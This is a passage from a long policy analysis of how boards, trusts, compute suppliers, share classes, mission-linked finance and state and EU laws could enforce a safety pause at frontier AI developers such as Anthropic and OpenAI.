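With minimum payments, the developer loses $24 billion over the six months and forgoes $6 billion of profit, so the pause costs $30 billion. Without the $18 billion of minimum payments, it would cost $12 billion. If the board instead withdraws only one model that brings in a third of revenue, and saves nothing on compute, the cost falls from $30 billion to $12 billion. Some customers would switch to the developer's older models, which would reduce the loss, but others might go to a competitor and not come back.

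Minimum payments also give the developer a reason to use its chips for research during a pause, since it has already paid for them and using them costs almost nothing extra. A board that stops sales but not training could therefore speed up work on the next model. If development is dangerous, and not just release, the board has to decide what the developer may use the idle chips for.

The same payments make a staff revolt more likely. In the earlier invented example, staff with a licence to the weights but no compute valued leaving at 65 and staying at 70. If the board decided on a pause and the compute bills lowered the value of staying to 60, those staff could credibly threaten to leave even without compute.

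Anthropic could probably afford a six-month pause. Payments over six months would be about $35 billion, half of the $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. That is about 14% of the combined total of the $131.9 billion it had in cash and short-term investments at the end of that month and the roughly $117 billion it expected to keep from its listing and a private share sale. Cancelling contracts would not save much. Radar Digital notes that agreements worth $213.8 billion have exit rights or unmet conditions, but only $4.3 billion of the next year's payments fall under them. The SpaceX contracts would help more if the pause came after March 2027, because 90 days' notice would then save about three months of fees, or $9.3 billion.

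A longer pause would be much harder, because Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it far less than it has promised to pay its suppliers. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. As of June 2026, Anthropic's signed customer contracts covered about $10.8 billion of future revenue, according to Kahn. Anthropic told investors that it had to "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

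Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints, according to EconoTimes. This gives the board some room for a pause. But the forecast still assumes growth, and revenue would fall far below it if the board stopped sales.

The question may soon become practical, because in November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which would bring further requirements into force. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Competition probably explains that better than compute bills do, since a rival could take Anthropic's customers even if Anthropic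 owed its suppliers nothing.

A different contract term would make pausing cheaper. A supplier could agree to suspend the minimum payments if the developer's board or trust formally halts a model for safety reasons, with the contract extended by the length of the halt. In the example, the developer would then pay the $18 billion about seven years later. A supplier with an 8% annual cost of capital would lose about $7.5 billion from the delay, and would presumably charge for that risk in advance. It would also want an outside expert to confirm that the halt was about safety, so that a developer with weak sales could not use a false safety claim to postpone its payments.

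### Cloud companies as enforcers

Since developers depend on a few suppliers, some researchers have proposed using those suppliers to enforce rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues, describes how a cloud company could protect models from theft, keep records of its largest customers, check what they are doing and cut off those who break the rules.

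A cloud company could do much of this without reading customers' data. Its billing system records how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and patterns in power use and network traffic help to distinguish training from serving users. Suppose a customer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations, a very large training run, on 100,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That takes

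10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A supplier would almost certainly notice 100,000 of its chips working together for a month. But a developer with five suppliers could run experiments with one, train with another and serve customers from the rest, and no supplier would see the whole project unless they shared records.

Cloud companies have cut off customers. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, because of violent posts, and Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit that had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A frontier developer would take longer to replace a supplier because it needs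 far more chips, but it could also switch if another supplier was willing to take it.

Suppliers also have a financial reason not to act. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with it. If enforcing a pause lowered Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, as much as Anthropic's minimum payments to it over two years. Google and Microsoft, which also own shares, would lose money too.

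Google, Microsoft and SpaceX train models that compete with Anthropic's, so they might welcome a reason to stop a rival, or threaten to find one during a negotiation. The suppliers' shares in Anthropic carry no general vote, but the suppliers' contracts give them rights over finance, deliveries and unpaid rent. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

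Suppliers also differ in how much they could afford to lose. *Adding it Up* compares the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's total revenue. The commitments equal 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Google's parent company and 63% for SpaceX. For Nscale, a young data-centre company, they are about 23 times its revenue. The largest suppliers could therefore cut Anthropic off without much damage to their sales, while Nscale would risk ruin.

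These conflicts make cloud companies poor judges of whether a model is dangerous, so they are better suited to carrying out someone else's decision. A developer's supply contracts could require the supplier to suspend training if an independent trustee gives formal notice, and forbid it to rent chips to a team that leaves over the dispute. The supplier would only have to check that the notice was genuine. Every large supplier would have to accept the same clause, or the developer's managers could move the work to one that had refused.

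A regulator could use suppliers in a similar way without the developer's consent. But it would have to watch for suppliers that were slow to report customers they owned shares in.

### Whether compute still holds a company in place

Control of compute can prevent a walkout only if the people leaving need a lot of it, and they may need less than the size of these contracts suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years has come from better algorithms rather than more compute. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

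At $3 per chip-hour and the speed used in the earlier calculation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $208 million, around 2% of the $9.86 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A well-funded team of departing staff could afford one such run.

They could also wait for training to become cheaper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and colleagues, puts results from many tests on one scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a year later, at a cost of about $35 million. After two years, the cost would be about $6 million. The leavers would already know many of the improvements, though trade-secret law limits what they may use.

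The estimate may be too optimistic for a small team. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the measured improvement comes from methods that help most when developers train at large scale. A team with few chips would gain less from these methods.

Matching last year's model is also a modest goal for people who want to stay at the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits his figures, in which the final training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Most of the rest goes on experiments, including failed ones, and on serving customers. People who leave can take the methods they have already found with them, but they need many chips to find new ones.

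Compute therefore limits staff's choice of destination more than their ability to leave. Those who start their own company may fall behind while they wait for a supplier with spare capacity, but Google, Microsoft and Meta already have enough compute for a whole team. Contracts that bind firms like these give a board the most protection.

AI that does research could shift power from a developer's staff to its compute suppliers. As models take over more of the experiments, the developer can replace departing staff by renting more chips, but it can't do much research if a supplier cuts off its access.

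## How company structures since 2023 deal with the threat to leave

Since OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman, OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their rules on who may overrule whom. Neither company can forbid its researchers to resign, but these rules can affect how much staff lose by staying, how much a board loses by giving way, and whether unhappy staff need to make threats.

### OpenAI after October 2025

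After the restructuring of 28 October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group and kept the power to choose the company's directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces that power to a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general. The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

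Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar commitments. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety or security, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance its mission against profit. OpenAI must give Jennings's office advance notice of significant changes to its governance. The foundation had a year to find at least two directors who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board. One is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who chairs the safety committee. The other appears to be Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. In 2023 he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

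These powers apply only to OpenAI Group, its directors and its releases. Researchers can still leave, and more firms could give them compute than in 2023. If a team rebuilt a halted model at another company, none of the commitments would apply there, and Kolter's committee would have no say over the model.

The power to halt one release may still be harder to defeat by threatening to leave than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because a halt harms the staff less. In the earlier invented example, a board decision cut the value of staying from 100 to 70, while leaving was worth 85. Halting one model might cut the value of staying only to 90, so staff would be worse off if they left. This would change if the halted model were the company's main hope of future revenue, or if the halt lasted for years.

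The committee acts late in the process. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal staff group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To block a release, the committee therefore has to overrule their approval, using evidence that mostly comes from Altman's staff.

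Many of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation itself has a similar conflict, because its grants depend on the value of its shares. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, its 26% stake was worth $130 billion. A halt that lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth would have left the foundation with $13 billion less to give away.

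Removing OpenAI's chief executive now reportedly takes a two-thirds vote of the directors. That rule is not among the commitments Jennings listed, so it probably comes from OpenAI's own corporate documents. It protects a chief executive from a narrower majority, though the foundation could presumably get around it by replacing directors first. The rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, when four of the six directors, exactly two-thirds, voted to remove him. The board lost that dispute even though it had enough votes to meet the current threshold.

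The attorneys general can make it harder for OpenAI to abolish the foundation's powers under pressure, since the company would have to warn Delaware first. They do less to protect the directors who use those powers. In 2023 the directors gave in by appointing their own successors, without changing any rules. A future board could also hand over to more compliant directors while every undertaking remained in force.

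### Anthropic's trust before the stock-market listing

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before the crisis at OpenAI. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The share of the board they elect was to grow in stages to a majority.

Anthropic also included what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter call these provisions a "kill switch" and note that their full details were not public.

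The missing details started an argument about whether the trust had any power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Defenders of the trust pointed to the company's charter. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, the charter let Anthropic convert the trust's special shares into ordinary ones only if the trust agreed. But loops presumes that the unpublished trust agreement also let a large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust. Both sides could therefore be right, because they were relying on different documents. The size of that majority matters most, because if it were 90%, any group with a little over a tenth of the votes could protect the trust.

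The trust had also left some of its power unused. In early October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred stockholders had elected one director, and the trust was entitled to elect four. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but not in most votes on releasing a model.

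One clause in that charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before it transferred the weights of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust time to act through its directors. The clause would presumably have covered a licence-and-hire deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, because Microsoft licensed the models, but it would not have covered a group of researchers who simply resigned.

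### The 2026 share classes

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes for its listing in November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes several of the terms, and Anthropic set out the basic rights on the cover of its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
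| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

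General matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them can control it (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A bidder with 60% of the Class A votes would then win 60% of the whole vote. If four founders agreed to oppose the bidder, it would win about 30%.

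If Anthropic listed on the stock market, this would largely protect it from the hostile bids in Hart and Zingales's account of amoral drift. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still lose each general vote to the founders. Even if the founders were deadlocked, the bidder could win only three of the seven board seats, because the trust elects the other four.

Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still just over half of the general vote. They would then have less to lose financially from a cautious decision, but nobody can vote them out if they make a reckless one.

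Class F disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders are in the company that holds it for a period of 90 days, so five would have to leave. If quitting Anthropic also means quitting that company, the founders would lose their voting control by leaving together. When several of them left OpenAI to start Anthropic, they had nothing comparable to give up. The rule raises A, the value of staying, for the seven founders, whom many staff would probably follow.

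After Class F ended, the board would divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Staggered terms slow a hostile bidder, who has to win several annual elections, but they would do little against a walkout. The trust would face less competition for control once the founders had gone, but it might be left in charge of a company that had also lost many of its researchers.

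Class N shares keep most business partners out of general votes. If a partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes, but Class A's votes still cannot exceed 49.9% of the total. A supplier with no votes can still pressure the company through its contracts. The listing weakened that pressure slightly in Google's case. Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the time, and Zinner reports that this left Anthropic able to request another $10 billion in conditional funding, down from $20 billion. Google can no longer withhold the money it has already paid if Anthropic's revenue falls during a pause.

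In October, the trust had four trustees for its five seats: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters because in Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who can't judge a proposal tends to approve what an informed subordinate suggests. The trustees can hire experts, but they would need to know when to distrust Anthropic's experts.

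*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust also has no power over daily management or strategy. To stop a model, the trust would have to persuade its directors or replace them, and the board would then have to overrule the managers. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee. In October its two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both held board seats that the trust fills. OpenAI's committee has a clearer power to block a release.

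Anthropic has planned for the trust losing its share. KSL reports that even if someone with no duty to the mission obtained the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The obligation would therefore survive a transfer of the share. But other parts of Anthropic are more likely to move than a single share that nobody can sell for a profit.

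### What a vote for staff changes

Class E is the most novel part of the design because it gives employees a formal vote as well as the option to leave. Anthropic limits this vote to "certain limited matters", which Popular AI calls "specified protections". Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These descriptions are consistent if the trust's powers are among the things Class E protects. The founders would then need the employees' consent to weaken the trust. This would protect the trust better than letting the founders act alone, but less well than requiring the trustees' consent.

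Suppose the trust's directors dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did, and the staff want him back. They can credibly threaten to leave only if they have an outside option worth more than staying, but they can vote without one. In the invented example, staff whose best outside option was to join each other valued leaving at 40, so a board could ignore them when its decision lowered the value of staying from 100 to 70. If the staff and founders can overrule the trust, they can restore that value to 100 without leaving.

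They can do this only if the founders are on their side. Otherwise they still have to rely on a threat.

| | Staff have no good place to go | Staff have a good place to go |
|---|---|---|
| The founders side with the staff | A vote can reverse the decision | A vote or a threat can reverse it |
| The founders side with the trust | The decision stands | Only a threat can reverse it |

A vote of this kind therefore adds to the power staff get from the threat to leave. A united staff can already defeat the trust when they have somewhere to go, and the vote lets them win even when they don't, as long as the founders agree with them. When staff have somewhere to go and the founders also agree with them, the trust loses with or without a vote, but the vote makes the dispute less destructive because customers and suppliers don't have to watch the company come close to collapse.

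A ballot could also give the board better information. Some OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter reluctantly. In a secret ballot, they could have supported or opposed Altman's return privately. A board that saw a narrow result would know that a mass exit was unlikely, and one that saw an overwhelming result would know of the threat before anybody resigned.

Staff who want more caution could use Class E to defend the trust against the founders, but only while they still work at Anthropic. The company issues the stock to employees, so people who resign presumably lose their votes. If 100 employees have one vote each and overruling the trust takes two-thirds of them, 34 opponents can block it. If ten of those opponents resign in protest before the vote, the 66 employees on the other side make up more than two-thirds of the remaining 90 and can overrule the trust. This is a clear case of Hirschman's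 problem, because each dissenter who leaves makes the next vote easier for the other side to win.

Because employees are superstakeholders, a decision that costs the company a lot of money would test their loyalty to the trust. Such a decision is also the most likely to prompt an override vote.

### Guardians who do too much, or too little

Fried and Reiter question whether companies should have bodies like these at all. They call the people who run them "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who answer only to themselves and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors whose interests clashed sharply with the mission from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

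Critics usually expect guardians to do too little. They argue that a company needs investors' money, a partner's compute and the goodwill of its founders and staff, so its guardians gradually come to accept whatever those people want. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes a similar argument.

Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but think guardians may also do too much. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to reward guardians for achieving it, and investors cannot replace guardians who choose badly. Guardians may therefore harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

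Ben & Jerry's is their clearest case. For about twenty years, its independent directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. After the directors' 2021 announcement about Israel, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the two sides went to court. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Ben & Jerry's ice cream continued to be sold in Israel despite the announcement.

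The directors failed mainly because Unilever could go around them. If Unilever had been unable to transfer the Israeli business, their decision would have ended the sales, as the directors intended, and also cost investors money. It is also hard to say how much of Unilever's loss the directors caused. Unilever's shares fell sharply in January 2022 when its attempt to buy the consumer-health business of the drug company GSK for £50 billion became public, because investors disliked the idea. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the article.

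Ben & Jerry's also shows that a prominent person's exit can have little effect. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025 and said that the company had lost its independence. Unilever still spun off its ice-cream business that year. Customers knew Greenfield's name, but production did not depend on him. In the terms of the earlier inequalities, Unilever's loss if he left, X, was too small to make it concede.

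OpenAI in 2023 is Fried and Reiter's other example of double trouble. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman came back, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. The directors did attempt a great deal, but the case supports the opposite criticism almost as well, because they gave way within five days to the people they were supposed to oversee. As at Ben & Jerry's, the guardians lost because someone else could take the work elsewhere. The two cases are therefore better evidence about guardians who can't enforce a decision than about guardians whose decisions stand.

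Fried and Reiter's account suggests that long-lived foundations that own companies don't contradict the pessimists. They explain that Bosch and Patagonia have guardians but no outside investors. Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk have both, but their controlling charities want much the same thing as the investors. On this account, guardians cause little trouble when the mission rarely costs money. These examples therefore offer little reassurance about a company whose mission might require it to stop selling its best model.

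Fried and Reiter consider an investor override the remedy most likely to reduce double trouble. If a large majority of stockholders can dismiss the guardians, investors can limit their losses, and guardians have a reason to avoid drastic decisions. But the override also makes guardians more likely to do too little, and it doesn't stop staff from leaving. If OpenAI's investors had been able to dismiss its board in November 2023, they would probably have done so that weekend. Altman would have returned sooner, and the board would have had even less time to find out whether the staff were bluffing.

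Anthropic's override has changed since Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. Investors who bought shares in the listing cannot win a general vote without the founders, even if they all vote together. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the trust now belongs to the founders and employees, the people whose departure would hurt Anthropic most. Fried and Reiter wanted the override to protect investors from guardians, but it now protects insiders instead, and investors benefit only when they want the same thing as the insiders.

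On the evidence so far, guardians at both companies seem more likely to do too little than too much. OpenAI's foundation depends on the value of the business it controls, and most of the foundation's directors are also directors of the business. Anthropic's trust left one of its board seats empty for months, and its powers now depend partly on the consent of people it may need to overrule. This judgement is uncertain because outsiders can't distinguish a committee that does nothing from one that quietly persuades managers to delay a model before it is announced. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they have to publish so little. Minutes showing how often OpenAI's committee had asked for changes, and how often it got them, would help settle the question.

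Guardians at one or two companies also have little influence over the others. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to quickly take up any profitable business that a company with guardians gives up. They also predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't dismiss. xAI was founded in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a weaker commitment than having guardians, but had dropped even that status by May 2024, according to CNBC.

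### Pay and debt that depend on the mission

Guardians would face less pressure from staff and investors if both groups lost money when the company abandoned its mission. Three financial proposals are designed to create such losses, and each needs someone to judge the company's conduct and someone to provide the money.

A company could give employees shares or cash that pay out only if it meets safety targets. In the invented example, staff valued their stake at 100, and a cautious decision cut it to 70. If half of that stake were instead a fixed sum, paid only if the company followed its safety policy, the decision would reduce the other half from 50 to 35 and leave the fixed half at 50, for a total of 85. Staff could get the same amount by leaving, so they would no longer gain by going. The safety payment has to be a fixed sum because extra shares would lose value along with the rest.

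Tying pay to safety is difficult because safety is hard to measure. The drilling company Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven people. Its formula used the rate and potential severity of injuries across the whole company, and both measures were very good that year. An AI company that paid bonuses for a low number of reported incidents would give staff a reason not to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. It would do better to reward them for finding problems and for obeying a formal order to halt a model.

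Outside evaluators could do some of the measuring. Anthropic and OpenAI already let evaluators work inside the company under contract, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to keep doing so whatever its rivals do. But a company that pays an evaluator or controls its access can decline to renew the contract. An evaluator whose report determined hundreds of millions of dollars in bonuses would come under much more pressure than one that only gives advice. A separately funded trustee should therefore choose the evaluator.

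Another proposal is a bond that the company has to repay only if it drops its mission. An investor who thought the company had an 80% chance of keeping its mission would pay only about $2 billion for a $10 billion bond, even before allowing for interest, and would make money only if the company dropped its mission. A charity or a government would be a better buyer, because it could pay the full $10 billion and treat the bond as a grant that it gets back if the company drops its mission.

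Few charities could afford a large enough bond. Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion when it listed, according to KSL. A $10 billion penalty is less than 1% of that. If dropping the mission raised the company's value by a tenth, the bond would have to be about $150 billion to cancel the gain.

Debt that converts into shares can impose a penalty that grows with the company's value. The law professors Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean proposed something similar for social enterprises in 2013. Investors would accept a low rate of interest, and could turn their loans into shares if the company abandoned its mission. If a company had 100 shares and lenders converted their debt into 25 new ones, they would own a fifth of the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would cost the existing owners up to $300 billion, less the debt the company no longer had to repay. Investors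 who care about the mission might buy such debt, and ordinary lenders might too if the interest were high enough.

If a lender converted a loan to Anthropic into Class A shares, the founders and staff would have a smaller financial stake but keep the same control, because new shares can't dilute Class F. A lender who wanted to restore the mission would also need special voting rights.

Both kinds of debt, like a clause that ends a licence, need a trigger that a court can check, such as the company giving up public benefit status, abolishing the trust or releasing a model that a safety committee had formally halted. A company could still avoid all of these triggers while its safety work slowly declined.

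Debt is an especially weak safeguard against a mass departure because it stays with the company. If the researchers leave for a rival, the lenders can convert their loans into shares of a company that has lost most of its value. The penalty may even encourage staff to leave, since a team that resigns before the company drops its mission can continue the work elsewhere without the debt.

Pay can still influence people who leave, because an outside trustee can hold part of it for several years and release it only on certain conditions. But in California those conditions can't simply punish someone for joining a competitor. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 1965, in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.*, that an employer could not take away a retired worker's pension because he had gone to work for a rival. The trustee could more safely base payment on what the employee did while at the company,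 such as whether they obeyed an order to halt a model. But a researcher who obeyed the order and then resigned to rebuild the model elsewhere would still be paid.

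## Public rules that follow the company, the model, the chips or the market

A statute can bind that researcher's new employer, but a trustee or lender of the old employer cannot. Governments have attached AI rules to developers, markets, chips, particular models and even researchers, and each choice leaves a different way to avoid the rules.

### Rules on developers in California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), which protects some AI whistleblowers, also sets safety duties for companies that build the largest models. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million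 in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, which must include how they stop insiders and outsiders from transferring unreleased weights without permission. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a small frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but risks no fine under it.

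The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of a frontier developer as SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer can't escape it by moving its offices while it still serves customers there. SB 53 has no such clause, so its reach over a developer that has left California is less certain. Neither law covers models that took 10²⁶ operations or fewer to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that includes most of the Claude models the company released in 2026.

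In an earlier version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on its duties. This version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing costs exceeded $5 million, and it banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

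The governor signed that version in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement has none of those three provisions. It also cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

Whenever a frontier model changes owners, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* still requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and three contact people. This helps officials find out who owns a model, but it doesn't make the new owner responsible for the old owner's safety plan.

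Even the deleted clause would not have covered the licence-and-hire deals of 2024 and 2025, because it applied only when the seller kept no rights. A startup that grants a non-exclusive licence keeps nearly all of its rights.

### A licence and a walkout under these laws

Suppose a large frontier developer called Alder has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In June 2027 it licenses the weights non-exclusively to another company, Birch, and most of Alder's researchers go to work there.

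Alder is still the model's developer under SB 53, because it did the training. It has to keep its safety plan as long as it counts as a large developer. If its revenue falls below $500 million in 2028, that duty ends in January 2029, even if Birch is still running the model. Alder must also report critical incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but it may never hear about an incident on Birch's machines.

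Birch's duties depend on what it does with the model and on how much it earned the year before.

| What Birch does | Who owes a safety plan for that model under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Runs Alder's model unchanged | Alder, while it counts as large |
| Fine-tunes Alder's model with 10²⁵ operations | Probably only Alder |
| Trains a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, having earned over $500 million the year before | Birch |
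| Trains the same successor, having earned less | Nobody |

The fine-tuning case is uncertain. California includes the original training run when it measures a model's computing power, so the adapted model totals 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and Birch has used only a tenth of that. A court might still decide that Alder's total counts toward Birch's.

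The last row matters most for a group that leaves to start its own company. A firm founded in 2027 had no revenue in 2026, so it can't count as large in its first year unless a company with enough revenue controls it. The subsidiary that Microsoft prepared for OpenAI's staff in 2023 would have met the revenue threshold immediately, because Microsoft's sales would have counted. An independent startup with the same people would not have had to write a plan for at least a year.

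Alder may also be able to grant the licence without publishing a report. California treats giving a model to a third party as deployment, which can require a published report, but it makes an exception when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Alder could argue that its former researchers needed the weights to continue developing the model.

General company law does little to fill these gaps. If Birch merged with Alder, the surviving company would take over the obligations of both. A firm that only buys assets usually doesn't take on the seller's liabilities. Courts make exceptions, for example when the buyer is the seller under a new name, but that exception would be hard to use here because Alder still exists and received a fee. These doctrines also deal mostly with who pays for past harm, so they are a poor guide to who must write next year's safety plan.

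New York's rules would produce nearly the same result. A licence doesn't transfer ownership, so it wouldn't by itself require a new disclosure statement. Alder might still have to file one if its three named contacts had left with everyone else.

A legislature could close most of the gap by treating a licensee as the developer of its own copy if it may modify the weights and has hired, say, a quarter of the licensor's researchers. Requiring both conditions would avoid burdening every small business that adapts a model. The draft federal Great American AI Act moves in the opposite direction. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill's definitions largely match the states' and its penalties reach $1 million a day, but it adds a revenue threshold for all frontier developers. A startup founded by a developer's former staff might then have no obligations under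 the bill until its sales had grown.

### Europe's rule on what a company sells

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

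Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

Moving a research team from San Francisco to Tokyo does not avoid this rule if the team's new employer wants European customers. The Act also does more than the American laws to settle who is responsible for a model that has been transferred. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In the invented case, that threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Birch's fine-tuning run uses only 10²⁵, so Alder would remain the provider.

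Alder might try to avoid this by clearly excluding Europe from its licence. If Birch still put the model into a product and sold it there, Birch would count as the provider under the guidelines. Someone would therefore have to meet the duties as long as the product was on sale in Europe. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and EU courts could read the Act differently.

One third of the original compute is a high threshold for a safety rule, because removing a model's safety training takes very little compute, as the Llama 2 case showed. A licensee could therefore make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider.

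A company can also avoid rules tied to a market by keeping its product out of that market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new Llama models that handle images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Its main complaint was about privacy law, but a company could do the same to avoid the AI Act. A company that withholds a model loses its European sales, and rivals that stay can take its customers. Withholding the model also does little to protect Europeans from the gravest risks, since a criminal elsewhere could use it to attack a European hospital.

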